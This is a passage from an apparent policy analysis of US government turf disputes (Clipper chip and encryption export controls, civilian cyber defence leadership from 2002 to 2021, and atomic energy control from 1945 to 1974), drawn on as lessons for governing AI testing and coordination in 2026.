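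3. Each chip also sends a short block of data, the "law enforcement access field". The block contains the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key, as well as the serial number and a checksum, a small number for detecting errors or tampering. A "family key" common to all the chips locks the whole block.
4. The receiving chip tests the checksum and refuses to unscramble the call if it is wrong.
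5. Police who have legal authority for a wiretap record the call and use the family key to read the serial number.
6. They send the number and proof of their authority to the two agents, who release their parts. The police combine these to unlock the temporary key, and with it the conversation.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in step 4 and described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The checksum was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values, and a user could test random blocks on his own chip until one passed. Blaze estimated that this would take about 42 minutes on average with his equipment. The other person's unmodified chip would accept the forged block and the conversation would be just as secure, but police who opened the block would find nonsense.

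A 42-minute wait is too long before a telephone call, but not before sending a file. NSA officials replied that a criminal had simpler ways to avoid the wiretap, such as scrambling the message with another program first. That was true, but the ease of avoiding the wiretap was also one of the main objections to Clipper. The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a more open inspection before NIST issued the standard could have dealt with such problems earlier.

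Clipper failed commercially for reasons that had little to do with Blaze. Because Skipjack was secret, manufacturers could supply it only in tamper-resistant hardware, while customers could get other encryption as software, some of it free. Foreign buyers had no reason to want a telephone whose keys the US government held. American buyers gained nothing from escrow either, since the agents kept the keys for the police and not for owners who had lost theirs. The government became the main customer. The Justice Department planned to spend about $12.5 million on the equipment, and NIST estimated that running the two escrow agents would cost $16 million a year.

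Use of the standard was voluntary, as NIST (1994) emphasised in the notice approving it. Five industry organisations and 200 individuals had asked for guarantees that it was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST replied that the administration would not propose a law to limit encryption. David Sacks had much the same fear about voluntary model testing in 2026, and the history of Clipper partly supports it. In 1997 FBI Director Louis Freeh asked Congress to require that encryption products sold in the United States allow police access, and the House Intelligence Committee added such a requirement to a bill. But the administration did not adopt Freeh's position, and the requirement never became law.

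### Exports move to Commerce

The government had more power over exports than over sales at home. It classed most strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department, and the NSA reviewed their products. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, but they generally could not export DES, which had 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper had 65,536 times as many to try with DES.

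In the first attempt to change the system, the State Department proposed to hand its authority over mass-market software, including encryption, to the Commerce Department because it thought such software was impossible to control. The Pentagon, with the NSA in the lead, refused, arguing that Commerce's controls were inadequate. Congress was considering a bill that would have made the transfer by law. In February 1992 the acting secretary of commerce warned that the president's senior advisers would recommend a veto, even though the bill would have given Commerce more authority.

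Representative Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced another bill in 1993. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that eased the rules on mass-market encryption, but the Intelligence Committee replaced that part with a request for a report. Vice President Al Gore wrote to Cantwell in July 1994, promising to study the effect of export controls and to consider other kinds of key escrow, including ones in which private parties would hold the keys.

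Congress had also ordered an independent study, which the National Research Council, a body that advises the government on science, published in 1996 as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The study committee included former senior security officials, and most members received classified briefings. The committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that the public could debate the policy adequately without the classified material. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States and that export controls be relaxed in stages, starting by making DES easy to export. It also advised the government to try escrow in its own systems before promoting it to others.

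Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list with Executive Order 13026 of 15 November 1996. Software companies had wanted this for years, but the security agencies won concessions in return. The order gave the Justice Department, and through it the FBI, a vote on encryption in the committees that review export licences, and the Pentagon kept its vote. Clinton also determined that exports could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products. This took away the industry's best argument, because the ordinary export rules made foreign availability a reason to lift controls. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.

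The jurisdiction had changed well before the policy did. The administration dropped the promise about key recovery in 1998, and in September 1999 it announced that it would relax export controls much further. Under the January 2000 rule, companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review. They could also export retail products to foreign governments, except those under American embargoes for supporting terrorism.

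### Three explanations for the outcome

Bargaining between agencies best explains the details of the policy. The vote Justice gained in 1996 and the technical review that survived in 2000 look like concessions to agencies that were giving something up. With its 1999 announcement, the administration also requested $80 million over four years to help the FBI deal with encrypted evidence, which looks like another concession. But bargaining doesn't explain why policy moved steadily towards freer exports. The NSA and the FBI were at least as strong inside the government as Commerce, and they had won most of the arguments until 1996.

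The pressure for change came mainly from outside the administration. Software companies lobbied against the controls, and civil liberties groups sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel held that the rules on publishing encryption code violated free speech, though the full court later agreed to rehear the case. By then, more than 250 members of the House had sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports, and the administration announced that it would loosen the controls before the bill came to a vote. The timing suggests that officials preferred to write the new rule themselves.

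Foreign encryption products were the opponents' strongest evidence. In April 1994 an American software trade association counted 763 encryption products worldwide, of which 340 were foreign. Stephen Walker, who ran a computer security company, showed senators DES products that the association had obtained from Denmark, Britain, Germany and Russia. The count came from the industry and may have included products that were poor or hardly used, but a ban on American exports plainly could not keep DES from a foreign government that wanted it.

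Foreign encryption products alone did not change the policy, however. They were already on sale in 1994, the president declared them irrelevant in 1996, and most controls lasted until 2000. They seem to have mattered because they turned a complaint about privacy into one about lost sales, which appealed to many more members of Congress. As commerce moved onto the internet, weak encryption also became a danger to American customers, and officials who had seen encryption mainly as an obstacle to spying had to consider the security of credit card payments.

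### The security agencies' case

The NSA had good reasons to want to see a standard early. Nobody could take back a method once NIST had published it, and Brooks argued that if the NSA had to wait for the public comment period, the technology would already be "out". The agency could also rarely explain its objections in public, because naming the foreign messages it expected to lose access to would have warned the people sending them.

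Export controls could also work even if some people got around them. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and American companies wrote much of the world's software. Keeping strong encryption out of the standard versions left many foreign messages readable, even if a careful spy could buy something better. The Office of Technology Assessment, which was sceptical of the policy, accepted that the controls might have substantially slowed the spread of encryption to adversaries, but complained that the government had offered little unclassified evidence of this.

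Clipper was a more serious attempt at compromise than its reputation suggests. Its cipher, Skipjack, had 80-bit keys, which made it far stronger than DES. A wiretap required legal authority and the cooperation of two agencies. France, by contrast, made users of DES deposit a key with the government. Many critics suspected the NSA had hidden a weakness in Skipjack, but when the agency published the cipher in 1998, outside experts found no practical way to break it.

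The NSA's expertise also improved civilian standards. In 1993 NIST issued a method for condensing messages for use with digital signatures. NSA researchers found a flaw in it a year later, sooner than NIST's own staff could have, and NIST corrected it. In 1998 academic cryptographers published an attack that worked on the original version but not on the corrected one.

All this shows why NIST needed the NSA's advice. It is a weaker argument for letting the NSA delay a standard in private, because the agency had an interest in the result. When the NSA opposed RSA, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had found a technical weakness or did not want people to have the method, because both kinds of objection reached NIST through the same closed working group.

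### Authority and expertise in 1987 and 2026

In both periods, one body had the formal authority and another had much of the relevant expertise. The Act of 1987 gave authority to NIST, but the best cryptographers worked for the NSA, and within two years NIST had agreed to do little about encryption without the agency. In 2026 the NSA's director had the authority, but CAISI, inside NIST, had most of the experience in every area except hacking.

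The main difference is that Congress passed a law in 1987. Socolar could compare the memorandum with the statute and identify where it conceded too much, and committees could make both agencies explain themselves in writing. Senator Budd had no such law to cite in 2026 when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish. Representative Obernolte's bill would provide one, but NIST's experience suggests that funding matters nearly as much as a legal mandate, since an agency that depends on the NSA for experts and on the Pentagon for money will find it hard to overrule either.

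## Who leads civilian cyber defence: Homeland Security, the NSA and the White House, 2002 to 2021

The encryption dispute was about standards, but the government also has to watch its networks for intruders, warn power companies and organise the response to attacks. Congress gave much of this civilian work to the Department of Homeland Security, which it created in 2002, while most of the skill stayed at the NSA. *Clarity of Leadership Urgently Needed to Fully Implement the National Strategy* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office), identified 23 federal bodies with a role in national cybersecurity.

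### A weak office in a new department

Homeland Security's first cyber office, the National Cyber Security Division, was several levels below the secretary. Its director, Amit Yoran, left after about a year, reportedly because he thought the Bush administration was neglecting cybersecurity, according to Scientific American's *Federal cyber security revolving door continues as Hathaway departs*.

In January 2008 George W. Bush began a larger and mostly classified programme, the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative. It expanded the monitoring of federal networks, for which Homeland Security needed the NSA's technology. That month Bush also set up a National Cyber Security Center inside Homeland Security to coordinate the defence of civilian, military and intelligence networks. Scientific American says the centre's head reported to two White House councils, while eWeek says he reported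 to the homeland security secretary. These conflicting accounts suggest that other agencies may also have been unsure whom he reported to.

Rod Beckstrom, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, ran the centre for a year and resigned in March 2009. In his letter to Secretary Janet Napolitano, he wrote that the NSA "effectively controls DHS cyber efforts" through staff it lent, technology it supplied and a plan to move the centre to the NSA's base at Fort Meade (Waterman, 2009). He called this a bad strategy because the culture of intelligence agencies is very different from that of people who run and secure networks (Hunton, *Director of United States National Cybersecurity Center Resigns, Citing Obstacles*, 2009). He also thought it dangerous to democracy for one organisation to handle all top-level government network security and monitoring.

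Beckstrom made these complaints under his own name, but he was also explaining why his centre had achieved little. He had written a book praising decentralised organisations, so he would probably have disliked NSA control however well it worked. According to Space Daily, Homeland Security replied that it had a strong relationship with the NSA.

His most specific complaint was about money. The centre received only five weeks of funding in a year, and he blames "roadblocks" from his own department and the White House budget office in SC Magazine's *DHS National Cybersecurity Center director resigns*. An office without money has to borrow people and equipment, and the NSA had plenty of both. Neglect by others may therefore have contributed as much to the NSA's dominance as the agency's own ambition did.

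Many experts had already concluded that the White House should take charge. A commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed a White House cyber office in December 2008. A panel that GAO convened early in 2009 agreed, and added that the office would need authority over budgets. Barack Obama appointed a White House Cybersecurity Coordinator in December 2009, though no statute required the post. Seven months later, GAO found that the coordinator's authority was still being defined.

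### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

A coordinator could bring agencies together, but private companies own most of the country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. A power company bears only part of the cost of a blackout, so it may spend too little on preventing one. This was the main argument for compulsory security standards, which only Congress could impose on a large scale.

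In February 2012 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins, Jay Rockefeller and Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have set compulsory cybersecurity standards. In July they introduced a revised version without the compulsory standards. WilmerHale's *Senate To Consider Compromise Cybersecurity Legislation* and a summary by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee describe the changes.

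| | February bill | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for critical infrastructure | Mandatory performance requirements | Voluntary practices |
| Who proposes them | Homeland Security | Private industry groups |
| Who approves them | Homeland Security | A council of several agencies, chaired by Homeland Security |
| Why a company would comply | The law requires it | Companies that take part receive benefits |

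The sponsors changed the policy to win over business and its allies, but the change reduced Homeland Security's authority because its secretary would now share decisions with a council.

Business groups, led by the US Chamber of Commerce, still opposed the bill. They had a reason to distrust its "voluntary" practices, because the July text let agencies that already regulated an industry make them mandatory. Paul Rosenzweig of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought even the revised bill was "likely to chill innovation without improving cybersecurity" (Rosenzweig (2012), in *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*). Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, that would have stopped an agency from issuing standards for companies until auditors confirmed that the agency itself met them. The amendment would have been a fair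 test of whether the standards were practical, but given the state of federal networks, it could also have delayed them for years.

The senators also disagreed about which department should receive companies' data on attacks. Such data can include customers' messages, so civil liberties groups did not want companies to send it straight to the NSA. In April the House had passed a bill that allowed this, and the White House threatened to veto it. IVN reports that the Senate sponsors reworked their bill after similar criticism, and the July version directed the data to civilian agencies. But some Republicans, including John McCain, considered the NSA and the military's Cyber Command far more capable than Homeland Security, so the change that satisfied the civil liberties groups gave those Republicans another reason to vote no.

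The bill needed 60 votes to proceed. In August it got 52, with 46 against, mostly on party lines, according to ZwillGen's *Cybersecurity Legislation Fails in the Senate* (2012). A second attempt on 14 November got 51, with 47 against. Business opposition probably hurt the bill more than the argument over data. The sponsors could have rerouted the data without giving up the bill's purpose, but they had already dropped mandatory standards and still could not satisfy the companies.

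### A framework instead of a law

Obama signed Executive Order 13636 in February 2013. The order could not bind companies without a new statute, so he used it to direct NIST to write a voluntary framework for them. NIST issued the framework a year later. It collects industry standards and good practices, with several "tiers" that let an organisation adapt it to its own risks and needs.

The order kept the part of the February bill that companies objected to least. NIST wrote the framework with industry, and most respondents to a survey by GAO, Congress's auditor, were satisfied with the process (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*). Homeland Security would have set the requirements under the bill, but under the order its role was to promote a framework written by another department.

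In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress made Homeland Security the main point of entry for companies that wanted legal protection when they shared cyber threat data electronically with the government. Homeland Security then passes the data to other agencies, including the Pentagon, so the NSA can still get it.

Nobody knows how well the framework has worked, partly because it is voluntary. According to FedScoop's *Agencies need to better track adoption of cyber framework in critical infrastructure*, which covers a 2018 audit, companies did not have to report whether they used the framework, and neither the responsible agencies nor the industries' coordinating councils tracked its use. The audit also found that some companies lacked the money or knowledge to adopt it, had more urgent priorities or faced other regulations that got in the way.

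In 2020 GAO examined 12 organisations, all of which used the framework at least in part and reported benefits. One said it had become better at finding and dealing with its risks. Because these were users reporting on themselves, their accounts are weak evidence about companies that ignored the framework. In 2022 GAO found that agencies had measured adoption in only three of the 16 infrastructure sectors and identified improvements in two.

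The best figure comes from the Environmental Protection Agency, which found a 32% increase in the use of recommended security controls at 146 water utilities. The framework may not have caused all of that increase, and the figure does not show that the utilities suffered fewer successful attacks. The results don't prove that mandatory standards would have worked better, but a mandatory system would at least have had to record who complied.

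### The White House drops its coordinator

In May 2018 the new national security adviser, John Bolton, abolished the coordinator's post days after Rob Joyce left it. An aide wrote in a memo that cybersecurity was already a "core function" of the national security staff (Security Magazine's *White House Eliminates Security Council Cyber Adviser Role*, 2018). Others suspected that Bolton did not want a rival centre of power inside the NSC (Civicas' *White House Eliminates Cybersecurity Coordinator Role*). Both explanations could be true. The staff did have cyber specialists, but a specialist who reports to the national security adviser is easier to overrule than a prominent coordinator.

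The White House then published a national cyber strategy and a plan with 191 tasks for the departments. GAO found that 46 of the tasks had no goals or timelines and 160 had no resource estimates. NSC staff told the auditors that the coordinator's duties had passed to a senior director, but did not say what those duties included. The departments were mostly reporting on their own progress, and no clearly identified official could hold them to the plan.

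Congress strengthened civilian defence at the department level in November 2018, when it turned an existing Homeland Security directorate into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Homeland Security could already order civilian agencies to fix dangerous weaknesses in their systems, and had done so at least eight times since 2015. Companies could still ignore CISA's advice unless another law required them to follow it.

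The agency's old difficulties persisted after it was renamed CISA. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) concluded that CISA lacked money and analysts, and that other agencies were still unsure who was responsible for what. CISA spent nearly 60% of its budget on federal networks and only 15% on supporting the private sector. Because it was part of a single department, it also had little means of persuading other departments to change their budgets or plans.

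### The case for a National Cyber Director

The Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up in the defence bill for 2019, included members of Congress, officials and outside experts. Senator Angus King, one of its chairs, wanted a single person to hold accountable, or "one throat to choke", as fellow commissioner Samantha Ravich recalls in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Coaching the Cyber Team* (2025). The commissioners considered leaving the job to the NSC's staff but decided that it involved too much work with companies and on budgets for them.

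The commission proposed a National Cyber Director in the White House, confirmed by the Senate. Congress created the post in the defence bill for 2021, overriding a veto that Trump had issued for unrelated reasons. The U.S. Code section *National Cyber Director* gives the director much less power than the commission wanted.

| | Commission's proposal | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Departments' cyber budgets | Departments must respond to the director's revisions before the budget office sees their requests | The director reviews proposals and advises departments |
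| Changes by the budget office | Significant ones need the director's concurrence | No such requirement |
| National cyber strategy | The director leads its development | The director advises on it and coordinates its implementation |
| Staff | About 50 | Up to 75 exempt from ordinary hiring and pay rules |

The director's power over budgets shrank from a right to block changes to a right to give advice. The law also says that nothing in it alters any department head's authority. John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who worked for the commission, explain in *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work* (2021) that Congress chose this deliberately because it rarely dictates how presidents use their advisers. They expected the director's influence to depend on closeness to the president, as it does for the chief of staff and the national security adviser.

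### Two people in charge

Joe Biden had meanwhile appointed Anne Neuberger, a former NSA official, as deputy national security adviser for cyber. She had been in the job for several months when the Senate confirmed Chris Inglis, a former NSA deputy director and Solarium commissioner, as the first National Cyber Director. John Nagengast, an NSA veteran, said the government had gone "from having nobody in charge of cyber to having two people in charge" (BloombergQuint's *Anne Neuberger, the Former NSA Official Shaping Biden's Cybersecurity Policy*).

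Inglis also started without funding from Congress, so the White House used $250,000 in contingency money for his office's first few staff. An infrastructure law later provided $21 million, according to the encyclopedia article *United States National Cyber Director*. By the time Inglis could hire widely, Neuberger had an established place in the NSC's meetings.

The arrangement worked fairly well for a while. In June 2022 the White House told Inglis's office to lead work on the national cyber strategy, a job Costello and Montgomery had expected Neuberger to do. Axios' *Biden's three-headed cybersecurity team* (2022) reports that in August most experts rated Inglis, Neuberger and CISA's director highly. The three had worked together before, and a run of serious attacks left them little time to argue over who was responsible for what.

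Six months later Inglis resigned. Bloomberg's sources blamed clashes with Neuberger and "competing lines of authority", according to The Hill's *Internal clashes reportedly led to White House cyber adviser's exit*. Neuberger said her office had supported his work but his office was "frequently unrealistic" about how the White House operated. The sources may have been Inglis's allies, but Neuberger's reply confirms at least that the two offices did not get on. The strategy, planned for September 2022, came out in March 2023, after he had left.

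This episode shows more about some of a coordinator's advantages than others:

- *Access to the president's decisions* seems to have mattered most from day to day. Neuberger had neither Senate confirmation nor a statute behind her post, but she worked inside the NSC, where departments settled policy. The Record's *White House cyber director’s office set for more power under Trump* says that the NSC overshadowed the director's office throughout the Biden years.
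- *A statute* kept the office alive when its director left, and no future national security adviser can abolish it by memo. But a president can leave the post empty. It was still vacant in July 2023, five months after Inglis resigned, as GAO (2023) complained.
- *Staff* helped the office write a strategy, but they arrived too late to help Inglis establish his role.
- *Budget power* remains untested, because Congress never gave the director more than a right to advise. A department that disliked his advice could ignore it unless the president or the budget office took his side.

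These appointments also bear on Beckstrom's complaint, because Joyce, Inglis, Neuberger and Inglis's successor, Harry Coker, had all worked for the NSA. This gave the agency's way of thinking a strong presence in the White House, though two of them still fought each other over authority. The government had few other places to find people with their experience.

### A single official for AI

The best argument for having a single AI official is that one person would be accountable when departments contradict each other or leave a task undone. Kevin Frazier makes a similar argument for strengthening the cyber director in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026). His model is the US Trade Representative. Congress created that post's predecessor in 1962 to reduce the influence of foreign policy on trade talks, and by the end of the 1970s the law gave the representative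 "primary responsibility" for trade policy. Frazier proposes similar statutory language for the cyber director, along with more authority over spending.

Trade is an encouraging precedent, but the trade representative's main task, negotiating with foreign governments, is easier to separate from other departments' work than AI policy is. An AI official with "primary responsibility" would have to take over decisions about exports from the Commerce Department, contracts from the Pentagon and testing from the NSA. Congress was unwilling to transfer that much authority for cybersecurity.

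An AI official would overlap with the cyber director from the first day. The law already makes the director the president's principal adviser on coordinating policy for emerging technology that could strengthen or weaken cybersecurity, which includes models like Mythos. Unless Congress or the president said which official decides, the two could repeat the experience of Inglis and Neuberger. No statute establishes Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, so a president can end it as easily as Bolton ended the coordinator's post.

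Congress would also need to settle the official's power over secret work. The cyber director's statute does not let him direct intelligence activities or change the classification of information. An AI official with the same limits could ask the NSA to publish a summary of its testing threshold but could not order it to. The statute also did not let Sean Cairncross command the Commerce Department, so his 2026 instruction that CAISI stop publishing must have relied on the president's authority or on Commerce's willingness to comply.

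Even a powerful coordinator would mainly help with disputes about who does what. The White House had a cybersecurity coordinator throughout 2012, but the Senate still rejected the bill because senators and companies disagreed about what the government should be able to require.

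## Atomic energy: military or civilian control, and one agency with two duties, 1945 to 1974

Homeland Security had to defend civilian networks with skills that mostly belonged to the NSA. Congress had tried to avoid that problem with nuclear energy. In 1946 it transferred the atomic bomb, and the factories and laboratories that made it, from the Army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 it told the Commission to help private companies build nuclear power plants and to make sure the plants were safe. This history supports the case for an independent AI regulator less clearly than you might expect, though some advocates cite it. Presidents later handed the weapons back to the armed forces with hardly any change in the law, and it is hard to show that breaking up the Commission in 1974 made reactors safer.

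### The War Department's bill

The Army ran the wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. In the summer of 1945 two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted a law for running it in peacetime. Their draft reserved four of the nine seats on a commission for Army and Navy officers. According to the minutes of the Interim Committee, which advised President Harry Truman on the bomb, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of the country's wartime science, wanted only civilians on the commission. Both still testified for the War Department's bill that October.

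Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October, and Truman asked Congress the same day to pass it. Accounts differ on whether the rest of the government had agreed. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the affected agencies had approved the draft. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other department had cleared it. Perhaps the War Department showed it to the agencies it thought relevant and skipped the budget office. If so, this may have done the department more harm than good, since a White House official later turned against the bill.

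In December Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a rival bill, which Congress amended heavily before it became law.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Part-time commissioners, with a powerful full-time administrator and deputy | Five full-time commissioners | Five full-time commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate |
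| Serving officers | Could be administrator or deputy | No place on the commission | One heads the weapons division, and others sit on a liaison committee |
| Information | Strict secrecy under the commission's rules | Free circulation of basic science | Secret unless the commission decides that publishing it is safe |

### How the president changed his mind

May's committee allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard mostly from people close to the War Department. Many Manhattan Project scientists were furious. They feared that an officer would run the programme as administrator, and that the secrecy rules would stop them from discussing their own work. Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, gives the maximum penalty for breaking those rules as ten years in prison, while the museum gives five. The physicist Leo Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby, and founded a federation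 of atomic scientists with a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters and one of the main union federations, among others, supported them.

May granted a second day of hearings. Szilard brought a petition from scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee. The scientists complained that the commission's security rules could keep its policies secret, leaving outsiders unable to criticise it. In 2026, Christopher Koopman and Merve Hickok made much the same objection to the NSA's classified threshold.

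The scientists and the public probably don't deserve most of the credit for defeating the bill, though the museum gives it to them. The scientists were divided. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. The bill also had influential opponents in government. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held it up in the Senate. John Snyder, who directed the White House office for converting the economy to peacetime and had influence with Truman, sent the president an analysis of the bill's faults, including its neglect of research into peaceful uses. The protests gave both men a reason to act.

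Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill late in 1945. McMahon had meanwhile persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy under his chairmanship, which took the subject away from the military affairs committee. He presented the dispute as one between soldiers and civilians. This was a little unfair, because the bill also provided for civilian control, at least on paper. But Truman adopted McMahon's position on 1 February 1946. His *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (Truman, 1946) asked for a full-time commission "composed exclusively of civilians" and a government monopoly on fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb.

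### The liaison committee and the secrecy rules

Groves objected that McMahon's bill had weak security and too small a role for the military. He also thought more eminent people would serve if the commissioners worked part-time. The Nuclear Museum credits him with persuading Vandenberg, who had stalled the Army's own bill, to propose a military liaison board. The public news in mid-February of a Soviet spy ring in Canada helped Groves. He told McMahon's committee in a closed session that a British physicist had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents.

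Vandenberg's amendment created the Military Liaison Committee, made up of representatives of the War and Navy Departments. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the Commission to consult the committee and keep it fully informed on everything the committee considered relevant to military uses, including making and storing bombs and deciding what to keep secret. If the committee thought a decision harmed the armed forces, it could complain to the secretaries of war and the navy. Either secretary could then take the question to the president, whose decision was final.

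These rights were stronger than consultation but weaker than a veto. The Act did not require the Commission to wait during an appeal, whereas the 1989 memorandum between the NSA and NIST stopped both agencies from acting until their disagreement was resolved. The War Department also lost its last attempt at a seat on the Commission. The House voted to add one military representative, but the senators refused, and Time reported that the House gave way in conference.

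The scientists did worse on secrecy. McMahon's first version promised free circulation of basic scientific information, according to a history by the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. After the spy scandal, senators changed the title of the section on information from "dissemination" to "control". The section now included a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it. The FBI had to investigate everyone who would have access to it.

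The museum concludes that the scientists got the restrictions on sharing knowledge relaxed, but this is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. The May-Johnson penalties that alarmed them in October were much milder than those in the Act Truman signed in August. The scientists had won the jurisdictional dispute, since civilians ran the programme, but their opponents got much of what they wanted in the policy dispute over secrecy. This was possible because a civilian commission can enforce strict secrecy as easily as an army can.

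### Who held the bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the president to transfer all atomic weapons to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on 1 January 1947. It also allowed him "from time to time" to have the Commission deliver weapons to the armed forces, so he could return them to military control without asking Congress.

*Guarding the guardians*, a study of civilian control over nuclear weapons, traces "assertive control" to the 1946 Act. Under assertive control, civilians hold the weapons themselves instead of just trusting officers to obey. The armed forces challenged this in 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. Defense Secretary James Forrestal argued that the people who might have to use the bombs at short notice needed to store them and practise handling them. David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, answered that the bomb was not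 an ordinary weapon and that civilian custody protected the president's authority over its use. Truman heard both sides in July and left the weapons with the Commission.

Forrestal had a serious argument for military custody. A bomber crew that had to collect its bomb from another agency could lose critical hours, and the military might discover only at the handover that nobody knew how to look after the equipment. Lilienthal argued that an officer could not fire a weapon he did not have, even if communications with Washington broke down. His argument depended less on technical facts than on how far one trusted the chain of command.

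Forrestal's side gained ground when the Korean War began in 1950. The Air Force wanted weapons near their possible targets, and Truman let it keep bombs without their nuclear cores at bases abroad. In 1951 he transferred a few complete weapons. Wainstein, who wrote the chapters on 1945 to 1953 in an official study of nuclear command, links the division of custody to this overseas deployment. Dwight Eisenhower went much further. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the armed forces held nearly every weapon from his presidency on, even though the 1954 law barely changed the section on custody.

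The exact pace of the transfer is hard to follow. In 1978 the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) compiled a long secret account, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, but the released copy is heavily redacted and many of the numbers are missing.

Practice had changed, although the statute still assigned authority as it had before. This was legal, because presidents were using a power that Congress had given them, and it did not end civilian control, because the president still had to authorise any use of the weapons. But the law prevented less than the people who had campaigned in 1946 to keep bombs out of military hands would have expected, because it included an exception that suited the way the armed forces planned to fight.

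### Promoter and regulator

The Act of 1946 also made a commercial nuclear industry almost impossible. The Commission owned all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity. Before licensing any industrial use, it had to send a report to Congress and wait 90 days. These restrictions suited a government concerned mainly with weapons, but Eisenhower wanted American companies to build nuclear power stations, partly to show the world a peaceful use for the technology.

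The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own and run reactors under licences from the Commission. It required the Commission to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards. The Commission still made nuclear weapons, which gave it a reason to resist a ban on testing them.

Giving both civilian duties to one agency was more reasonable than it looks now. There was no industry yet, and secrecy had kept almost everyone who understood reactors inside the government's programme. A separate safety agency would have had to hire from the Commission or wait years to train its own experts. Rules written without much experience of reactors might also have been too loose in some places and too strict to meet in others.

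Congress and the White House could easily see whether companies were building reactors, but they couldn't tell whether a reactor had avoided an accident because of good rules or luck. The Atomic Energy Commission's leaders therefore had more to gain from promoting nuclear power than from regulating its safety. Utilities worried about safety too, but mainly about who would pay after an accident. In 1957 Congress capped their liability, which removed one obstacle to building plants and some of the financial pressure to make them safe.

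### The emergency-cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, because the waste products in the fuel go on decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt quickly. An emergency core cooling system is supposed to flood the core with fresh water before that happens. By the late 1960s companies were ordering much larger reactors, and experts could no longer be sure that the building around a reactor would contain a melted core, so the emergency cooling had to keep the core from melting.

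In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The tests showed that the calculations behind emergency cooling systems were less reliable than the Commission had thought, although the equipment was too crude an imitation of a power reactor to prove that real systems would fail. In June 1971 the Commission issued interim criteria for the systems and kept licensing plants.

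Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the criteria in individual licensing cases. One of the Commission's own licensing boards then said it did not have enough information to approve new applications. The Commission responded with national hearings, which began in January 1972 and ran well into 1973. Some of the most damaging testimony came from experts at its own laboratories, who said they doubted the calculations.

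Walker and Wellock, historians of the Commission's successor, write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that the Commission acted hastily to keep the issue from damaging public confidence or delaying licences, when it should have taken time to study the uncertainties. This made its critics more believable when they said that it cared less about safety than about promoting nuclear power and developing the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses.

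Funding was part of the problem because the division that developed new reactors also controlled most of the safety research, and it gave priority to the breeder. The Commission's regulators had to ask that division for experiments on the ordinary reactors that utilities were building. Even without an order to ignore a danger, the regulators could lack the evidence to prove it because the division had not paid for the tests.

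The Commission held the hearings, its own scientists testified against it in public, and the final criteria of late 1973 were somewhat stricter than the interim ones. This suggests that it was not determined to hide the problem. But it took outside critics and a reluctant licensing board to bring this about, and the companies kept building in the meantime.

### The split of 1974

In October 1974 Gerald Ford signed a law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The law gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and reactor development and nuclear weapons to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy three years later.

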